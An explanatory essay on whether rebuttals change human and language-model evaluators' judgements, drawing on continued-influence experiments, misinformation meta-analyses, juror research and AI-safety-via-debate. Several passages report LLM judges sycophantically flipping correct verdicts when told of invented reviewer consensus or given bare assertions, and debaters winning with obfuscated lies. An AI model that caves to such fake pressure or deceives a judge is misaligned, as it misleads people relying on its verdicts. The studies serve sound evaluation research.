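# Do Rebuttals Change Evaluators' Minds? The Evidence from People and Language Models

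## What a rebuttal is and how its effect is measured

A rebuttal is a correction or counterargument to a claim, or to a verdict that someone has already given on the claim. For example, a newspaper might fact-check a politician's statement, or an author might reply to a hostile peer reviewer. The evaluator is whoever weighs the claim against the rebuttal and reaches a judgement, and is called the judge when the judgement is a verdict. Psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have run experiments on whether rebuttals change evaluators' judgements, and some have asked whether the changes are improvements.

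Evaluators now include LLM judges, which are large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) instructed to grade, classify or compare pieces of work. Developers use them to score other models' answers, filter content and stand in for human raters during training. People use human and LLM judges for much the same reason. Questions such as whether a manuscript deserves publication, or whether a chatbot's reply to a borderline request was harmful, have no answer key that a clerk or a short script could apply.

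*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of LLM judges by researchers at Meta, includes a hypothetical case in which a judge labels five chatbot replies as safe or unsafe and gets three right. A user then tells it, falsely, that three independent safety reviewers all reached the opposite verdict, and supplies their supposed arguments. The judge changes four of its five verdicts. Two of the changes are corrective flips (from wrong to right), such as relabeling as unsafe a reply that went along with a disguised harmful request. The other two are corrupting flips (from right to wrong), such as relabeling harmless cooking advice as unsafe after the same sort of message. The judge therefore still has three right out of five. Counting only the changed verdicts would show that the judge is easily swayed, but not whether the changes made it more accurate.

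### Before the ruling and after it

A peer reviewer has usually filed a score by the time the author's reply arrives, unlike a juror, who hears both sides before voting. Because the reply challenges that score, the reviewer has to decide whether to give up a position as well as weigh an argument. Motives unrelated to the argument's merits, such as pride in the first answer or a wish to please the challenger, can then affect the decision.

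Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the effect of the setting from the effect of the argument. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two language models disagreed. One question asked for the name of the fallacy in a sarcastic "Yeah, right". One model chose "appeal to indignation", and the other chose "horse laugh", the fallacy of ridiculing an argument without answering it. In one condition, the first model received the second model's full reasoning as a follow-up message from a user. In the other, it saw both answers side by side and picked the more accurate one. Averaged over eight models, the first model chose the other model's answer 56% of the time in the follow-up condition and 44% of the time in the side-by-side condition. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. Because the setting affects the outcome, a result from one setting cannot substitute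 for a result from the other.

### Four measures and their comparison groups

*Movement* is how far a judgement shifts when a rebuttal is added to the claim. To measure it, a researcher needs a comparison group that judges the claim without the rebuttal. When the challenge comes after the verdict, the equivalent is to ask the evaluator again without offering anything new. The nine models in *Jagged Judges* changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts, on average, when the researchers repeated the question, inserted a random string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments. A challenge that flips 8% of such a model's verdicts may therefore have had no effect.

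*Remaining influence* is the gap between the judgement after claim and rebuttal and the judgement of people who never met the claim. It therefore needs a group with no claim. In the experiments of *Did he or didn’t he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man named John, including one that John had an affair with his best friend's wife. One group later read a retraction of the affair. A second group read no retraction, and a third read a neutral statement where the affair would have been. Comparing the retraction group with the second group gives movement; comparing it with the third gives remaining influence. (Where a retracted claim goes on shaping people's reasoning although they remember the retraction, psychologists speak of the continued influence effect.)

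Combining these two quantities can hide a correction's effect. In 2023 the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin pooled 75 studies of corrections to scientific misinformation and reported that the corrections had, on average, not succeeded. Their average counted belief change as positive and the misinformation's remaining influence as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to concluding that a diet had no effect when a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds lost five, because the five pounds lost cancel out the five not lost. When Simmons separated the two quantities, corrections had shifted beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 of the misinformation's effect remained. The pooled figure was 0.11. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracin (2025),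 in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had never suggested corrections had no effect, and that pooling let them use more of the literature, since only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities rather than just one. Simmons and Butler's group have the stronger argument, at least for anyone who wants to know whether corrections work.

*Discrimination* is how much more often sound rebuttals change a judgement than unsound ones do. Measuring it requires sound and unsound rebuttals that match in length, tone and confidence. Researchers who test only one kind can badly misread their results. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that a warning which makes people doubt all news will look like a success if researchers show them only false headlines. Since true news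 is far more common than false, such a warning could do more harm than good. Jury researchers similarly distinguish sensitivity, which means trusting weak evidence less than strong, from scepticism, which means trusting all evidence less.

A rebuttal can produce a lot of movement with little discrimination between wrong and right answers. The most persuasive message that Kim and Khashabi tried was a bare assertion, "The answer should be C", with no reasons. It persuaded the models 84.5% of the time. It overturned 93% of their wrong answers but also 76% of their right ones, a gap of 17 points. Side-by-side comparison changed far fewer answers and had a gap of nearly 25 points.

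These figures count a rebuttal as good if it points to the right answer, as experiments on language models usually do. But a rebuttal can support the right answer with false evidence. For some of its tests, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) had a model write convincing but fabricated support for the correct answer. An evaluator that switches after reading it has made a corrective flip, but has also been persuaded by invented evidence. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes SycEval, an earlier test of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, whatever the evidence), for counting every change between right and wrong as sycophancy. A model that accepts a valid correction is therefore scored the same as one that gives in to pressure. A careful test has to record the quality of the argument separately from the truth of its conclusion.

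*Durability* is how much of the change remains days or months later. Measuring it requires a delayed retest of both the people who saw the rebuttal and a comparison group who didn't, because beliefs also drift without a rebuttal. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* summarises a study in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs immediately but showed little sign of a long-term effect. The researchers suggested that the large amount of other pandemic news may have weakened the fact-checks' effect.

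### When challenges raise accuracy

For two-way verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, a short calculation connects flips to accuracy. Suppose that a share $a$ of the first verdicts is right, and that a challenge overturns a right verdict with chance $h$ and a wrong one with chance $c$. The right verdicts that survive make up $a(1-h)$ of the total. The wrong verdicts that turn right add $(1-a)c$. So

$$\text{new accuracy} = a(1-h) + (1-a)c$$

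Subtracting the old accuracy $a$ leaves a change of $(1-a)c - ah$. Accuracy rises only when $(1-a)c$ is greater than $ah$.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and, when challenged, gives up half of the wrong verdicts. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 800 start out right and 200 wrong, and the challenges correct 100 of the wrong ones. If the judge also gives up 10% of the right verdicts, 80 become wrong, and accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.82. If the judge gives up 15% of them, 120 become wrong, and accuracy falls to 0.78. In the second case, 120 of the 220 flips, or 55%, are corrupting, meaning that they turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Accuracy falls even though the judge is more than three times as likely to give up a wrong verdict as a right one, because there are four times as many right verdicts to lose.

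In general, $c$ must exceed $h$ by a factor of more than $a/(1-a)$, and that factor climbs steeply:

| Share of first verdicts that are right | Factor by which $c$ must exceed $h$ | Highest tolerable $h$ if $c$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |

An accurate judge must therefore discriminate very strongly between its wrong and right answers before challenges help. Some models manage this, but not all. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) replied to models' multiple-choice answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On a set of science questions, a small open model called OLMo-2 repaired 36.8% of its wrong answers and dropped 12.8% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.9. At its starting accuracy of 76.6%, it needed a ratio of about 3.3, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, though with 500 questions the margin of error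 includes zero and a small gain. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, started at 85.9% on questions from the same test and gained 3.9 points, because it repaired half of its wrong answers and dropped only 3.6% of its right ones.

The same arithmetic applies when nobody argues. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question a second time. On school-level maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of its day, corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell, from 93.6% to 92.1%.

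$c$ may also shrink as $a$ grows. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate model got 94% of its answers right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors unaided, while two weaker models corrected 27% and 29% of theirs. Presumably the few mistakes a strong model makes are hard for it to detect. At those rates, changing slightly more than 1% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel the gain. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, shows a similar pattern across questions. When five models reviewed their own work, they spoiled 342 answers and improved 233. The loss was largest on easy questions, where the first answer was most likely to be right. In about 70% of the spoiled cases, the model had reported a fault that wasn't there.

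If a rebuttal lowers a judge's accuracy, further rounds don't restore it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the chance of correcting a wrong answer ($c$) and the chance of giving up a right one ($h$) stay fixed, and that each round starts only from the latest answer. It shows that accuracy then converges on $c/(c+h)$, whatever its starting value. In the worked example, that is 83% for the judge who gives up a tenth of the right verdicts and 77% for the one who gives up 15%.

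The mix of questions in an experiment therefore matters. Kim and Khashabi chose theirs so that roughly half of the first answers were right. At that level, any positive discrimination raises accuracy, and their bare assertion would raise it by about nine points. If the same rates held for a judge who was right 80% of the time, accuracy would drop to 38%. The rates would probably differ somewhat for a better judge, but they would have to differ enormously for accuracy to rise.

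Rebuttals can raise accuracy without a better judge if the challenger chooses targets well, because $a$ in the formula is the share of right verdicts among those *challenged*. The judge described earlier gives up half of the wrong verdicts and 15% of the right ones when challenged. If a critic attacks all 200 wrong verdicts but only 200 of the 800 right ones, the challenges repair 100 verdicts and spoil 30. Accuracy then rises from 0.80 to 0.87, whereas challenging every verdict would lower it to 0.78.

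Computing any of these quantities requires knowing which verdicts are right, so experimenters rely on exam questions, planted falsehoods and cases that experts have already labelled. Most of the questions judges handle have no answer key. Applying the measured rates to those questions assumes that the judge and the people challenging it behave in much the same way when nobody can check the answer.

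## Three views of what rebuttals do to a judgement

Most researchers who study rebuttals hold one of three views, or some mixture of them. On the *correction view*, evaluators update towards good evidence, so a sound rebuttal brings a judgement closer to the truth. On the *residue view*, they update only partly, because the original claim has already shaped what they remember and how they explain events. On the *cue view*, evaluators often move for reasons unrelated to truth, such as the challenger's authority, the number of people who agree, or the mere fact that someone has objected. (These names are shorthand, not the researchers' own.)

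### The correction view

Some early research suggested that correcting a political falsehood could make partisans believe it more firmly, which researchers call the backfire effect. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter spent months testing for this effect with thousands of participants, and told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had found no consistent evidence of it. People across the political spectrum were happy to move "at least some of the way" towards the facts. Participants were especially glad to accept a correction that contradicted the other side, but political loyalty didn't make them move away from the facts.

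In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, a summary of Wood and Porter's research, Flynn and Li suggest that people accept corrections that embarrass their own side because most people avoid the mental effort of arguing back. That would explain why people change their minds, but not why they would favour good evidence. A reader who accepts a true correction because arguing is tiring would presumably accept a false one for the same reason. Butler and colleagues' case for corrections also doesn't show that people favour good evidence, because it rests on studies of corrections to misinformation and not on comparisons of sound rebuttals with unsound ones.

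AI research offers a mechanism that ties rebuttals more closely to truth. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, who may know far less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

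The main reason to believe this is that a lie has to fit everything else the judge might find out. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters can see a photograph and the judge can't. Alice honestly says it shows a cat, while Bob has to argue for a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to invent something else, which gives Alice another claim to test. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal. In informal games the honest player usually won. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, adds that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair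 to the liar, because detailed lies are hard to construct.

A critic also needs to expose only one flaw, whereas a liar has to defend the whole story. This lets the critic shrink a dispute that is too large for the judge. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but Bob can demand a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob picks that one. After about twenty halvings the dispute concerns one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. (Irving and colleagues also prove formal results of this kind for idealised debaters and judges.)

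Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any debater whom the opponent catches in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that this rule and the claim that lies are easy to expose together imply that the best debaters never lie. The game doesn't force debaters to lie either, because unlike opposing lawyers, they choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

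Irving and colleagues treat their claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The photograph and the primes are favourable cases because both disputes end in a fact the judge can check. Other arguments combine many weak pieces of evidence, so refuting one settles little. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. A debater might also win with an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw is too hard to pin down.

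The judge is another weak point. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues list this belief bias among their concerns. They also expect that a judge may keep believing a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that a different point was misleading. So a critic can expose a lie and still fail to persuade the judge. The residue view and the cue view both concern how this failure happens.

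### The residue view

Psychologists who hold this view start from the continued influence effect. The standard example is a series of reports on a warehouse fire, which *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) adapted from earlier work. One report states that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and another that the closet was in fact empty. When later asked what might have caused the toxic fumes, readers still tend to mention the paint and gas.

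Johnson and Seifert considered two explanations. Readers may draw conclusions from the claim about the paint before the correction arrives, and then fail to find and revise them all. Or they may return to the claim itself whenever they need to explain something later. If failed revision were the only cause, an immediate correction should work better than a delayed one, because it leaves readers little time to draw conclusions. It worked no better, which suggests that readers still draw new conclusions from the claim after it has been corrected.

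The claim seems to survive because it explains something. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), readers kept using discredited information when it supplied a cause, but not when the text had mentioned it only in passing. Supplying a different plausible cause weakened the effect more than a plain denial did. A reader who gives up the paint and gas has no explanation for the intense fire. The least favourable result comes from *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, where participants who read only a vague correction with no alternative cause referred to the false information as often as people who had read no correction.

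*The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022), a review of this research, describes the claim and its correction as both remaining in memory and competing for attention. Psychologists disagree about why the claim sometimes wins. On the *integration account*, the reader never properly connected the correction to the claim, so presenting the two together should help the reader notice the conflict. On the *selective-retrieval account*, the reader stored the correction well enough, but the claim comes to mind without it. Finding a claim familiar takes less effort than remembering that a newspaper later withdrew it. The claim's influence should therefore grow as people hear it more often and as time passes, and the review cites evidence for both. Preliminary brain-imaging studies also link this influence to retrieval,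 although they suggest that people actively recollect the false claim and don't merely find it familiar.

People who remember the correction also show the effect, so forgetting can't fully explain it. Not knowing about the effect can't fully explain it either, since *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that warning people in detail beforehand reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

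Chan and Albarracin add that a small reduction in belief may not be enough to change attitudes or behaviour. For example, a parent whose confidence that a vaccine is dangerous falls from 80% to 60% may still refuse it. Anyone who cares about the decision needs to know how much belief remains, as well as how much the correction removed.

But a corrected claim's continuing influence is an error only if the reader had good reason to accept the correction in full. Ecker and colleagues point out that discounting a correction can be rational when its source has little credibility. For example, a reader who trusts the fire investigator's first message more than the second should still give the paint some weight as a possible cause.

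### The cue view

In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that trial judges should screen scientific evidence for quality. The justices expected cross-examination and opposing experts to protect the jury from any bad science that got through. In effect, they assumed the correction view. The psychologist Margaret Kovera spent much of the next thirty years testing that assumption. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reports that cross-examination and opposing experts worked only some of the time. Opposing experts typically made jurors question whether scientists in general accepted the research, and the jurors then doubted both experts.

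Jurors who can't assess a study's methods may be treating disagreement itself as a sign that the science is unsettled. That would be reasonable if lawyers and experts attacked weak studies more than strong ones. But Kovera and colleagues also asked attorneys how they would cross-examine an expert, and they questioned a well-designed study as often as badly flawed ones. If real challenges follow the same pattern, jurors can learn almost nothing about a study's quality from the fact that it was challenged.

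The leading explanation for language models is sycophancy. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings reward models for giving in, according to earlier research cited in *Jagged Judges*. A model might then carry the habit into its work as a judge. Consistent with this, *Jagged Judges* found that on the first challenge, judges changed their verdicts most often when the challenger claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. Mild doubt, a plain counterargument and an appeal to expert authority all had less effect. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a cue suggesting that the majority preferred one answer multiplied the odds of a flip by 4.7 compared with a neutral note, and an appeal to authority multiplied them by about 3.

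Human evaluators face similar pressures. A peer reviewer who moves towards colleagues' scores after reading their reports may have learned something from them, or may dislike standing alone. Ecker and colleagues report that people treat familiarity and fluency (how easily they can take in a message) as signs of truth, so repetition raises belief in both facts and falsehoods. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits and More Effective* found in an experiment that readers believed a correction more when its source had expertise and integrity.

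Many of these cues can be evidence, so responding to authority or consensus isn't irrational in itself. An expert is more likely than a novice to be right about the expert's own subject, and three independent reviewers who all disagreed with a verdict would give the judge a good reason to reconsider it. But these cues are easy to fake. The three reviewers in *Jagged Judges* didn't exist, and a judge that gives weight to reviewers it can't check will do so for anyone willing to invent them.

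### How all three can be true

The three views can describe the same result. Suppose that 30% of people who have never heard an accusation think an official is dishonest, and that 70% think so after hearing it. A sound rebuttal lowers the figure to 45%, and an unsound one, delivered just as confidently, lowers it to 50%. Proponents of the correction view can point out that the sound rebuttal removed 25 of the 40 points the accusation added. Proponents of the residue view can point to the 15 that remain. Proponents of the cue view can note that the unsound rebuttal removed 20 points, so most of the movement didn't depend on the quality of the argument.

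The correction and residue views overlap too. Ullrich Ecker co-wrote both the review on resistance to correction and the paper by Butler and colleagues, who acknowledge that corrections rarely eliminate misinformation's effects. Chan and Albarracin, on the other side of that dispute, likewise find both a correction effect and a remaining influence almost as large. The two camps agree on the broad pattern and differ mainly on which part of it to stress.

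Different views may also fit different evaluators, or one evaluator on different questions. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections reduced participants' reliance on misinformation by 0.47 standard deviations where scepticism was low, but had no significant effect on the same participants where it was high. Kovera found that a well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, which tested model judges, each extra 0.1 in the margin by which a judge favoured its first choice roughly halved the odds of a flip. A model judge might therefore resist cues on clear cases and follow them on close ones, where people most want a second opinion.

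### Where the views part

Five questions separate the views, and for each of them some results would count against at least one view.

1. How much of the claim does a rebuttal remove? The residue view would be in trouble if people who read a bare retraction, with no replacement explanation, ended up judging just like people who had never met the claim. The correction view would be in trouble if sound rebuttals produced almost no movement, or made people believe the claim more. The cue view makes no firm prediction here, since pressure can move a judgement a little or a lot.

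2. Does the change last? If people drift back towards the claim as the correction fades from memory, that favours the selective-retrieval account and counts against a strong correction view. A shrinking effect doesn't prove that they have drifted back, however. In the example of the official, belief among people who heard only the accusation might fall from 70% to 50% as they forget it, while belief in the group that heard the sound rebuttal stays at 45%. The rebuttal's measured effect would shrink from 25 points to 5 although nobody had relapsed. The cue view suggests a different test. An evaluator who gave way merely to please a challenger should return to the first verdict when someone else asks the question afresh.

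3. Do sound rebuttals do better than unsound ones? This is the most direct test between the correction and cue views. If sound rebuttals change many more judgements than matched unsound ones, the evaluators must be responding to something in the argument. If both kinds change about the same number, the correction view fails for those evaluators, however much they move. The residue view is compatible with either outcome.

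4. Does pressure explain the change? A researcher can keep the argument fixed and remove the signs of authority, consensus or displeasure. If the judgement moves just as far without them, the cue view loses its explanation. The reverse test keeps the pressure and removes the reasons. Kim and Khashabi's finding that a bare assertion persuaded models better than anything else they tried is awkward for the correction view on this test. It isn't decisive, because a confident assertion from someone well informed carries some evidence. A better test would also tell the evaluator how reliable the challenger has been, and check whether assertions from an unreliable challenger lose their force.

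5. Does an opponent make the judge more accurate? The natural comparison is between judges who hear a debate and judges who hear a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. If the opponent adds nothing, or if liars gain more than honest debaters as both become more skilled, then exposing a lie isn't enough to defeat it, and the case for debate fails in that setting. Irving and colleagues name another warning sign, which is a judge whose opinion still swings with every new statement at the end of the debate. The residue view implies that the first speaker may keep an advantage even after a good refutation, and researchers can check for this by swapping the order. Higher accuracy with an opponent would count against a strong cue view.

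## How much of a false claim survives its correction?

The residue view predicts that people who read a plain retraction will still judge differently from people who never saw the claim. Psychologists have mostly tested this with versions of the warehouse fire story, counting how often readers mention the retracted paint and gas cylinders when they explain the fire. They usually find that the claim keeps some influence after the retraction, but their estimates of how much vary widely.

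### The experiment step by step

In 1992 Johnson and Seifert gave 64 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of thirteen short messages about the fire, one to a page, and asked them not to turn back. The fifth message made the claim about paint and gas in the closet, and a later one retracted it. One group read the retraction immediately after the claim, and another read it as the second-to-last message. A third group never read the claim, because its fifth message said the closet was empty.

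After reading, the students wrote a summary from memory and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required an inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" A question like this doesn't mention paint or gas, so a student who brings them up does so unprompted. The last two questions asked whether the students had noticed a correction. A coder who didn't know which group a student was in counted the answers that fitted a story of carelessly stored paint and gas.

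| Group | Inferences that fitted the claim | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Never read the claim | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Retraction immediately after the claim | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Retraction near the end | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The first group scored above zero on inferences because the coder also counted answers that blamed carelessness in general. Subtracting that group's score puts the claim's remaining influence at between two and three inferences per student. Everyone who read the late retraction recalled it, as did 91% of those who read the early one. Excluding the few who forgot didn't change the pattern.

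Nobody in this experiment read the claim without a retraction, so it measured what the retraction left behind but not what it removed.

### Supplying another cause

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added the missing group and also tested a correction that gave readers another cause for the fire. Of the 81 students who read the story, some also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and several emptied steel drums, which suggested arson.

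| Group | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Claim, plain retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Claim, retraction, evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson, no claim | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain retraction had almost no effect. When students also read evidence of arson, their inferences about paint and gas fell most of the way to the level of students who had never read the claim. But no group read the claim and the evidence of arson without a retraction, so the evidence alone might have caused this drop.

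Direct mentions hardly fell at all. They include mentions in the free summary, where a student may only have been reporting what an earlier message said. A count of mentions can therefore make a claim look more alive than it is. In another experiment in the same paper, about 65% of the students mentioned the paint or gas at least once without adding that it wasn't there. When the researchers asked outright what was responsible for the fire, only 13% named them. (The story also mentioned a short circuit, so some students may have thought of the paint as fuel and not as the cause.)

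Later experiments with the same story gave inconsistent results. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) reports four online experiments. In the first, 78 people typed their own answers, and a plain retraction clearly reduced references to the paint and gas. In a larger one, with 157 people, it made no detectable difference. When 166 other people instead divided points among listed explanations, the retraction again had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that a retraction has only a small effect on typed answers, and that experiments of the usual size can't detect it reliably.

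These readers may be reasoning correctly. The messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas would explain much better than stationery. Suppose a reader trusts the retraction enough to leave only a 10% chance that the closet held paint and gas, and thinks the explosions and fumes are five times as likely if it did than if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 36%, so the reader can reasonably suggest gas cylinders as a possible cause of the explosions. The measured influence of a claim after its retraction is therefore an upper limit on readers' error, at least in stories whose other details fit the false claim.

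### A gap in the story or a failure of memory

One explanation for the claim's remaining influence is that a plain retraction leaves a gap in the reader's mental model, a picture of how causes link the facts of an event. Readers then keep filling that gap with the retracted cause.

This would account for Johnson and Seifert's finding that information mentioned only in passing has little influence. In one version of the story, the closet was empty from the start, and a shop across the street from the warehouse sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Afterwards, 80% of the students who read this version could say what the shop sold, so the idea of paint and gas was available to them. But the group averaged only 1.13 inferences about paint and gas, compared with 3.40 among students who had read the claim about the closet and its retraction. In their 1994 paper, Johnson and Seifert also found no effect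 when an intervening task merely brought the idea to mind.

Experiments on impressions of people fit the same explanation. *Did he or didn't he?* notes that some earlier studies found that a retracted claim about a person had a lasting influence and others found none. In two of its own three experiments, but not the third, readers fully discounted the retracted statement. One possible reason is that such experiments usually describe a person through a list of unrelated acts, so removing one leaves no gap in a causal story. Those two experiments are also the clearest cases of a plain retraction working completely, which the strongest form of the residue view would rule out.

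The rival explanation, the selective-retrieval account, is that people fail to recall the retraction when they need it. Connor Desai and Reimers produced some of the best evidence for it by including people who read the retraction but had never read the claim. These people learned only that "a closet reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. They had no earlier story about paint to revise, yet they referred to the paint about as often as people who had read both messages. Perhaps they remembered the paint but forgot that the closet had been empty. A defender of the gap explanation could reply that these readers also had explosions to account for, and that they could have found a cause in the retraction itself.

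Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the two explanations against each other with 435 participants. In their story, a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish in the water. One source blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and a second clears it. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned which it was just before reading the source's message, and others just after.

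If credibility affects how people build their picture of the event, it should matter only when they know about it while reading. If it affects what they retrieve later, it should also matter when they learn about it after reading but before the final questions. Credibility changed the claim's remaining influence only when participants knew about it before reading. The researchers also asked participants for their thoughts on the story after each of the two key messages. Answers given after the retraction accounted for all of the effect of the first source's credibility, but only part of the effect of the second source's credibility.

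This is good evidence against a purely retrieval-based explanation. The timing result is stronger evidence than the answers to the questions about people's mental models. People could answer those questions, like the ones in the final test, with the original accusation, so both sets may partly have measured the same judgement. Hey and colleagues also regard the two explanations as compatible, and report some effects that the mental-model account can't explain alone. Both processes probably contribute. If so, how much of a false claim's influence remains should depend on whether the claim explained anything and how easily people recall the retraction.

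### What the pooled studies show

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies and usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. The false claims had shifted people by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Corrections moved them back by 1.14 to 1.33, and a shift of 0.75 to 1.06 remained.

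Those figures support both the correction view and the residue view, but they are inconsistent with each other. The effect that remains after a correction should equal the claim's effect minus the correction's effect. Subtracting even the largest correction effect from the smallest claim effect leaves 1.08, slightly more than the largest remaining effect that the analysis reports. This is probably because the figures come from different experiments. The analysis therefore doesn't show precisely what share of a claim survives.

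Corrections worked less well, and more of the claim persisted, when people had come up with their own reasons for believing it. A correction may not address those reasons. For example, a reader who decides that the warehouse owner must be careless can keep that opinion after learning that the closet was empty. But a meta-analysis compares different experiments, and those that invite people to give reasons may differ in other ways that could explain the result.

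The evidence on detailed corrections is similarly puzzling. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the 2017 analysis found that a detailed counter-message persuaded people better than simply labelling the claim as wrong. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* also recommends giving a detailed reason. Yet the review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* notes that, in the same analysis, more detailed messages were also associated with greater persistence of the false belief. Both findings could be true if researchers tended to write detailed corrections for the claims that had changed people's beliefs most, because those corrections could remove more of the false belief and still leave more of it behind.

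*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a far smaller remaining effect after correction than the 2017 analysis did. The correlation was −0.05, which was barely statistically significant. That is about 0.10 standard deviations, less than a seventh of the smallest figure in the 2017 analysis. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, suited the audience's worldview or came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when the claim had a credible source, when people had heard it several times before the correction, or when time had passed between the claim and the correction. Johnson and Seifert found no such effect of delay, but their longest delay was only a few pages of reading.

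Averaging the two analyses wouldn't resolve the large gap between 0.10 and 1.06. A remainder in standard deviations depends on how far the claim originally moved people. A remainder of 0.10 would mean an almost perfect correction if the claim had shifted opinion by 3 standard deviations, but if it had shifted opinion by only 0.15, most of its effect would have survived. The type of claim may matter too. *Processing of misinformation* cites research suggesting that corrections may be 60% less effective against real misinformation than against claims invented for an experiment.

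Some analyses don't measure how much of a false claim survives its correction. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025) pooled controlled experiments on texts that name a misconception and explain why it is wrong. These texts consistently did better than ordinary ones. This is evidence that rebuttals shift people's views, but comparing two kinds of text can't show how far readers still are from someone who never held the misconception.

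### The dispute over science misinformation

Chan and Albarracin's 2023 meta-analysis described attempts to debunk science misinformation as, on average, "not successful". After some coding mistakes were fixed, the average across 245 effects was 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. But that average combined measures of how much of the misinformation's influence corrections removed with measures of how much remained afterward.

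To see what such an average means, suppose people who never hear a claim rate its truth at 20 out of 100, and people who hear it without a correction rate it at 60.

| Rating after the correction | Removed | Left, counted as negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | −40 | −20 |
| 40 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 20 | +40 | 0 | +20 |

On this scale, a correction that does nothing scores −20, and one that removes half of the claim's effect scores zero. Chan and Albarracin confirm in their reply to Butler and colleagues that zero represents as much correction as persistence. An average near zero therefore suggests that corrections removed roughly half of the claims' effect, which most readers wouldn't infer from the words "not successful".

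The average also depends on which comparisons are available. In the middle row of the table, a researcher with three measurements of what the correction removed and one of what it left would get an average of +10, even though people's beliefs are the same. The real data had a similar imbalance, with 45% of the experiments measuring only the correction's effect and 27% only persistence. Simmons attributes the slightly positive average largely to the greater number of correction effects.

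Chan and Albarracin separated the two quantities and estimated the correction effect at 0.39 and the remainder at 0.34. Simmons's figures of 0.48 and 0.39 are slightly higher because they come from a different statistical model, but the difference does not affect the dispute.

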